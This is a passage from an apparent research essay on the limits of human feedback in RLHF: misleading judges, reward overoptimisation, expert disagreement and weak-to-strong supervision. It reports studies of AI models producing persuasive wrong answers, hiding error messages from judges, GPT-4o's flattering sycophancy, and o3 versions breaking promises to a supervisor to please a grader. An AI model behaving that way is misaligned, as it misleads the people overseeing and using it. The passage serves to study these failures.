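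Experts have vetted few problem statements so long in advance. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force also came with a Lean certificate, and mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement captured the informal one. Fukui argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the proof's author chose it. An AI model that writes both the statement and the proof could produce a proof that Lean accepts but that answers a different question.

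Reading a statement is usually far less work than refereeing its proof, so formal checking restores much of the advantage that Leike's argument relies on. But it doesn't show why the theorem is true. Within a week, a rewrite had reduced the proof to about 113,000 lines, but a 265-page guide for human readers still took thirteen of its key hypotheses as given. Formal checking also works only for claims that someone can state formally. Nobody can write a treatment plan's correctness as a theorem, because it depends on facts about the patient and on what the patient wants.

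## Training a model against judges who can be misled

The AI systems in First Proof hadn't trained on the referees' verdicts. In RLHF, a policy trains on a prediction of its judges' verdicts, so its outputs move towards whatever the judges accept. If the judges keep accepting one kind of wrong answer, training can make it more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The models were small even by 2024 standards, and critics have since found serious problems in part of the experiment. But the study is still one of the few direct measurements of what happens to human judges when a model is trained on something close to their approval.

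### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the right answer. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

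The reading task used Llama 2 and the programming task used DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both models first learned to imitate example answers, then were trained with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task. They trained a task-specific one on people's ratings of answers and arguments about such passages, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies.

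The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate the judges. In a pilot study, judges had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges. The true standard, passing every test, correlated with the judges' verdicts at only 0.49.

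Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading task. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programming task. The judges had 3 minutes per reading question and 10 minutes per program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

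| Setup | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from harder questions. The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71–90% of individual judges, depending on the setup.

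An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so taking a majority vote would probably have made these labels even less accurate.

After RLHF, the policies made mistakes that were harder to spot. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more believable, and their causal errors were subtler. Wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the obvious slips that judges looked for first. They also tended to pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the one written before passed 58.3%, but only the program written after RLHF convinced its judge that it was correct.

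As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true standard. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Problems in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports on problems in this experiment's code. In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage while it was scoring the policy's answers, so neither could tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 88% of the shortened passages left out information needed to answer the question.

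The policy could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so better arguments were almost the only way to earn more reward. When the critics reran the original code, each trained policy settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

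In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defend the design as a simulation of flawed supervision. They argue that real judges often don't have time to check a long document and that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the measured effects are probably much too large.

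The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more of those policies' wrong answers still stands. But it is now doubtful whether an ordinary training run would produce such policies. The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case, in which neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the truth. An annotator who can't follow a proof at all may be in a similar position, but most annotators know more than that reward model did.

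The programming result is better supported. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the reward was a rule based on two easy tests, whereas a developer with 34 good tests for each problem would use all of them. Judges who write easy tests will naturally approve of programs trained to pass easy tests. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward closely copies its judges' habits, but not that a reward model trained on human verdicts would copy them as closely.

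Neither experiment tested judges who knew less than the model. The reading judges mainly lacked time. They would have had to read at about five times normal speed to finish a passage in three minutes, while the gold labels came from readers with unlimited time. A lack of expertise could have the same effect, since it also makes judges reliably miss some errors, but more time might not help them.

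### How a shared mistake becomes a target

Suppose that a model doesn't know the answer to a question, so every answer it writes is wrong (the numbers are invented). One answer in ten contains a made-up quotation. Judges accept 20% of the wrong answers without a quotation and 70% of the wrong answers with one, so they accept

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%

of the wrong answers overall. A reward model trained on their verdicts learns that quotations are good. The error is systematic, so more labels don't remove it.

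The developer now samples 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. The chance that at least one of the 16 contains a made-up quotation is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. If the reward model always favours quotations, then 81% of the selected answers contain one, and the judges accept

0.19 × 20% + 0.81 × 70% = 61%

of them. The judges have exactly the same skills as before. They make more mistakes because selection has replaced errors they usually catch with errors they usually miss.

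Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how often the policy writes made-up quotations. It can also produce answers that the original model would almost never have written. Most of the new answers contain quotations, and if the developer asks the same judges for fresh labels, they approve of them again. A developer who measured the judges' accuracy before training would miss the problem. So would one who tracked only approval, because the rise in approval of wrong answers from 25% to 61% would look like progress.

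### Over-optimisation

Training also exploits mistakes that the reward model makes but its judges wouldn't. This is one cause of over-optimisation, in which continued training on an imperfect reward raises that reward while performance on the real goal stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true standard and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models' scores.

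The true score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Two formulas fit the true score well. With d as the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point (the quantity that InstructGPT's penalty limits), the improvement was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α measures how much the policy gains from early optimisation, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Under the best-of-n formula, the improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 24 million would leave the policy no better than at the start. The researchers fitted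 this formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for drifting had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the true score it reached at a given distance.

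The larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster. The true scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between true and predicted scores. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy always does more damage to the signal. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

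Fresh labels help more. If the developer divides the training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero shows that with k rounds, both the best distance and the improvement at that distance are k times as large as with one round. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

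According to Aouad and colleagues, the amount a policy can safely drift grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the drift from best-of-n sampling is also roughly the logarithm of n, a developer with twice as many comparisons can safely choose among about twice as many answers. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score.

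Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose predicted reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of predicted reward brings, on average, half a point of true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improved them.

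"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a fixed model as the true standard. Its scores were correct by definition, so it couldn't be misled. The paper states that its curves leave out labellers who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If a policy has exploited only the reward model, a developer can usually find out by having people read its outputs, but in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people's approval went up.

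### Judges with false beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved what must go wrong when judges see only part of what an AI does. In their theory, the judge forms a belief about what happened from a partial observation, then bases approval on that belief. The judge reasons sensibly and knows that some behaviour is hidden. With unlimited data, RLHF learns this approval perfectly and trains the policy to maximise it.

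Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average approval. For each outcome, the judge's approval is either too high or too low by some amount. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that earns the most approval can't raise true value, which was already at its maximum, and can't lower approval. Unless one policy is best by both measures, approval minus true value must therefore increase. So the judge must overestimate the new policy more than the old one, underestimate it less, or both.

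One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the judge reads. Suppose the installation fails half the time, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the judge is 80% confident in success when the log shows no errors. These numbers are also invented.

| Policy | True value | Average approval | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its errors | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
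| Hides its errors | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Hiding errors doubles the approval without improving any installation. Lang and colleagues call behavior deceptive inflation if it raises approval and also makes judges overestimate the work more, whether or not the AI intends to deceive anyone. They call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to make its good work more visible, as a child might by cleaning only the rooms where a parent is watching.

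The same equation applies to the programming result, where approval rose by 14.3 points and the judges' total error rate by 14.4. When outputs are either right or wrong, approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs that judges wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject. If correctness didn't change, then nearly all the additional errors were wrong programs that judges accepted. The same calculation for the task-specific reading reward gives about 11 points of additional wrong acceptances and 5 points of additional wrong rejections.

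Hidden behaviour differs from behaviour that judges can see but don't understand. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to both. Their example is a judge who has the whole of an attempted proof but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the proof is correct", and assume that

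true value = Σ (how far each feature is present) × (how much the judge values it)

approval = Σ (how far the judge believes it is present) × (how much the judge values it)

A developer who knew what the judge believed could use the judge's approval to work out what the judge values. The robot hand described earlier moved in front of an object and seemed to grasp it. Ordinary RLHF rewards the hand for being in front of the object. If the developer knew that the judge believed the hand had grasped the object, the developer could reward grasping instead.

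This method works only if the judge's beliefs vary enough. If a judge believes that every elegant proof is correct and every clumsy one is wrong, approval alone can't show whether the judge wants elegance or correctness. The developer must also know which features the judge has in mind, and nobody can list them. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as a substitute, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Even if the method worked, it would establish only that the judge wants correct proofs, and the developer would still need a way to check whether a given proof is correct.

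### An update that pleased users

Judges can also approve of the wrong thing when the task requires no special knowledge. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

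The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

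OpenAI had some warning. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users had liked it in trials that compared it with the previous version, and OpenAI released it. Those trials were a poor check on the new reward because they too relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model trained to get a thumbs-up was likely to do well in them.

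This case is about approval more than expertise. Most people can recognise flattery, and users complained within days. If the flaw had been a persuasive error in a legal argument, few users would have known to complain.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes without representing the judge, as with the 16 sampled answers. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

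A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how any model had behaved.

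Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main change was that it broke the promise far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

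Harmless preferences gave a similar result. The researchers invented preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set those other parties against one another, the models' choice between them changed comparatively little from version to version, so the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents. The method also gave the expected result on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted that version's behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

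If this tendency extends to human judges, correct labels on easy questions wouldn't remove it, since honest work and work meant to please the grader get the same reward there. Their rewards differ on the questions that annotators get wrong. A model that predicted its annotators' judgments could also adjust when the developer replaced them, whereas a learned habit such as inventing quotations might no longer be rewarded.

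The experiment by Højmark and colleagues can't show whether o3 had learned anything about the mistakes people make, because the grader in their documents was an automatic program that scores code and no one acted as an annotator. They also studied a single training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

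## Three psychiatrists rating the same answers

When a model misleads a judge, someone with more time or knowledge could still give the right verdict. But in some fields the best-informed judges disagree, and no slower or stronger method could supply a gold label. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied one such field by having three certified psychiatrists rate the same AI answers.

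The researchers wrote 90 messages that a distressed person might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all of them, giving 360 answers. The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Their scores matched poorly, even though they shared a rubric that described each score and had spent 90 minutes together practising with it and discussing their differences.

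### Two measures of agreement

Scores vary because some answers are better than others, because some raters are stricter, and because each rater reacts to particular answers in their own way. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

Each V is the amount of variation from one of those sources. An ICC of 1 means that all raters give any one answer the same score, and 0 means that none of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

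Krippendorff's alpha is based on how much disagreement would remain if someone shuffled all the scores at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement after shuffling)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Data with an alpha below 0.67 are usually considered too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
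| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Averaging the ratings of k raters raises the ICC to k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). To reach 0.75, which counts as excellent, a developer would need 8 psychiatrists like these for active listening and 32 for boundaries. The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI and recommends professional help.

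Four of the alphas are negative, though only the one for boundaries is clearly below zero. A difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, although Jafari and colleagues interpret negative values roughly as a sign that the raters held opposite opinions. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their scores always differ by two points, whereas half the pairs would match if we shuffled the scores. Alpha is therefore about −1, even though the raters never disagree about which of two answers is better.

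For the boundary scores, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4.

A rater's strictness doesn't affect RLHF comparisons, so these statistics probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would have chosen different answers. C would still have been a problem, because C would have scored both answers 2 in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs. C's scores contained almost no information about which answer handled boundaries better.

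### What divided them

The researchers also measured how far each answer's scores were from their average. The distance was largest for answers about hallucinations (0.602 points), suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

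The raters differed consistently. A gave an average score of 4.19, B gave 3.76 and C gave 3.64. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of ratings and a lower one in 15%.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave different accounts of what makes an answer good. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. C thought about how people from different cultures would take the same words. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy.

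Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that further calibration wouldn't reconcile them. That may be true, but the rubric also contributed to the disagreement. A 4 for boundaries required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a psychiatrist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. A and C seem to have resolved this ambiguity in opposite ways, and two separate scales might have removed much of the gap between them.

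The harm scores also don't fit the paper's account of C. The researchers write that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors (4.73 and 4.78). But a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did.

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are a very small sample. Each rated every answer once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same scores a week later. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof because it shows that experienced clinicians with a shared rubric can disagree this much, though a different three might have disagreed less.

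### Disagreement in ordinary preference data

Annotators also disagree about everyday requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which at least three people judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

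The researchers read samples of these disputes to find the causes, and a dispute could have several. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of each sample, the request was ambiguous and the two answers were based on different interpretations. Most of the disputes were about taste or interpretation, but factual errors and other defects played a part in 14% and 24%, because some annotators missed them or gave them less weight than others did.

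Reward models learned little about which pairs of answers annotators disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's majority labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Those scores would reward a policy almost as much for taking a side in a dispute as for following a consensus.

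People disagree with each other partly because each person is inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. Participants repeated their preference for 74% of the pairs in which they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of those in which they had called it slightly better.

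Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings express no preference. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version of the same request 0. In 17% of the 281 cases where one person rated two equivalent requests, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

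They sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference forms on the spot and depends on what comes to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable when someone repeats or rewords the question.

The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages describe only the inconsistent ratings. The researchers told the two types apart by judging which exchanges are worth having an opinion about, so the percentages also depend on that judgment.

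Inconsistency may also bias the labels. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent annotators are too permissive. It could also be that someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

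### How better models could lower agreement

Agreement can fall even if annotators judge as well as before. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the better answer less often as the reward gap between two answers shrinks, so they also agree less often. The last column of the table shows how many people would have to judge the same pair for the majority to be two standard deviations above an even split.

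| Reward gap | Picks the better answer | Two annotators agree | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 7 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 67 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | about 400 |

If a model improves until all its answers to a question are about equally good, annotators move down this table. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, for which they hired five people with postgraduate degrees, mostly computer scientists, to rank long research reports by six AI systems. Two experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing reports from the best and worst systems, but only 55.3% when comparing the top two. This measure of agreement is stricter than most, because it counts a tie from one expert and a preference from the other as disagreement. The top two systems were also variants of the same system, so their reports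 may have been similar in ways other than quality.

Picking the worse of two answers does little harm if they really are almost equally good, but the table shows the gap that annotators perceive. Suppose two legal memos look equally good, but one relies on a repealed statute. Agreement will be close to 50%, as it would be for two sound memos, so the developer can't tell from the labels that this choice mattered. Automated judges may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and model judges tracked human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality.

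Agreement could also fall once every model gives the right crisis number, because the remaining differences between answers may concern matters that divide clinicians, such as how directive a chatbot should be. Suppose half of clinicians choose answer A 90% of the time, and the other half choose answer B 90% of the time. Two clinicians picked at random would agree half the time, as they would if everyone were guessing. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward gap of zero in both cases.

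Repeating even a small share of the comparisons with the same clinicians would help a developer distinguish a real split from a lack of opinion. Clinicians with a firm view would make the same choice 82% of the time, and those who were guessing would do so 50% of the time.

No one appears to have published a study that tracks rater agreement on the same tasks across successive generations of models. GDPval's experts agreed less about stronger models, though partly because those models won more often. The psychiatrists disagreed least about Llama 3.2, the oldest model, but almost as little about GPT-5.

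*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison across model generations. Six clinicians rated 30 simulated conversations for each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They agreed most about GPT-4o, the oldest of the three. In practice rounds, they had been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more complicated responses. But with so few conversations per chatbot, the margins of error overlap. The case that better models lower agreement therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and on comparisons made at a single point in time, like Hwang and colleagues'.

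### What disagreement means

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators answer as the system's designers would if they had time. A disagreement means someone has misunderstood the designers, who can overrule anyone. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences and had those researchers settle hard cases in a shared chat room.

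When annotations are treated as evidence, annotators report on something that doesn't depend on them. If they are reporting a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, and two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, and more or better-informed annotators should help. If they are reporting a community's opinion, such as what people find offensive, the disagreement is the information the developer wanted, and a majority vote discards it.

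On the authority view, annotators are a representative sample of the public with some right to decide, like a small legislature. A vote settles the question without showing that the losing side made a mistake, so low agreement is not a sign of failure.

The psychiatrists' ratings mix these roles. Whether an answer makes suicide more likely is a question of fact, so if the psychiatrists disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out who. Whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI is partly a question of fact, since reminders might protect users or drive them away, and partly a decision about what the product should be. Three psychiatrists don't represent the public, so that decision falls to the developer or to a more representative group. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting judgements on each in a way that suits it.

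Coyne also suspects that vague instructions cause some of the low agreement in RLHF. OpenAI told its contractors to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. Under extension, the designers can clear this up by saying what they meant. That gets harder when a model's work goes beyond what the designers know, because a researcher who knows no psychiatry may have no view for the psychiatrists to extend.

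### Averaging the scores or keeping them apart

When A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and C scores it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, but neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because they consider it a policy decision that looks like a statistical one. It creates a standard of care that no clinician chose.

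Averaging is still reasonable for some factors. It preserves what the raters have in common, and it nearly doubled the ICC for active listening. It does the most damage when raters split into two camps, because the average may suit neither.

Several methods keep the disagreement in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at recognising disputed pairs, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose whose judgements count and in what proportion. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so that each rating can be labelled with it. They also suggest that the system act more cautiously, or call in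 a person, on topics where experts disagree most.

Another option is to look for answers that no camp rejects. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) guards against errors in reward models by training policies on a weighted mix of a main reward and the worst case across a set of reward functions. With one reward function for each school of psychiatry, the same approach would favour answers that every school finds tolerable, though such answers might be bland or might not exist.

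These methods cost more because a developer needs several experts to rate each answer to detect disagreement, and three ratings give only a rough idea of how expert opinion is distributed. The methods can also preserve mistakes. If two doctors disagree because one missed a dosage error, the developer should correct the label rather than record both views. The policy also still has to give each user one answer. A crisis line might reasonably give more weight to clinicians who put safety first, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious.

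The main alternative is to write better instructions, and the study by Bentley and colleagues shows how much agreement is possible. Their clinicians used the rubric from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, one of the topics that most divided the psychiatrists. The clinicians had training, a form with 30 specific items, and feedback after each set of 30 conversations, and their alpha was 0.77. In an earlier round with little training, which *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes, clinicians' ratings matched only 36–48% of the time, depending on the factor. The two rounds used different statistics and versions of the test, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

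All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that shared habits may have inflated their agreement. Even so, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other rated it as potentially very harmful.

Clear instructions can also hide a disagreement between raters by deciding the question for them. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot loses points if it never tells or reminds the user that it is an AI, which is close to Rater C's position. A clinician who shared Rater A's view would follow the instruction and give the same score as everyone else. Alpha would rise even though the clinicians still disagreed and hadn't learned whether reminders help.

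That may be acceptable if the developer is open about it. The rubric draws on clinical guidelines and public comments, and *VERA-MH* (2026) expects it to change as professional consensus does. A written rule is at least easier to challenge than a choice hidden in an average. A developer could also have a few clinicians rate a sample of answers before they see the rubric. If they split into camps at first but agree once they use the rubric, the agreement came from the rubric, and the developer knows which of its rules need a better justification.

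## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

If neither more experts nor clearer rules can fix the labels, a developer might hope that the model learns the intended behaviour despite their errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI. They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they trained a large model on labels from a smaller one, which stood in for the human annotator. The larger model usually outperformed its supervisor, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation, but the effect was smallest in the task closest to RLHF.

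### A small model in place of the annotator

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had no training beyond predicting text. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did three things:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained only on those labels.
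3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the ceiling model.

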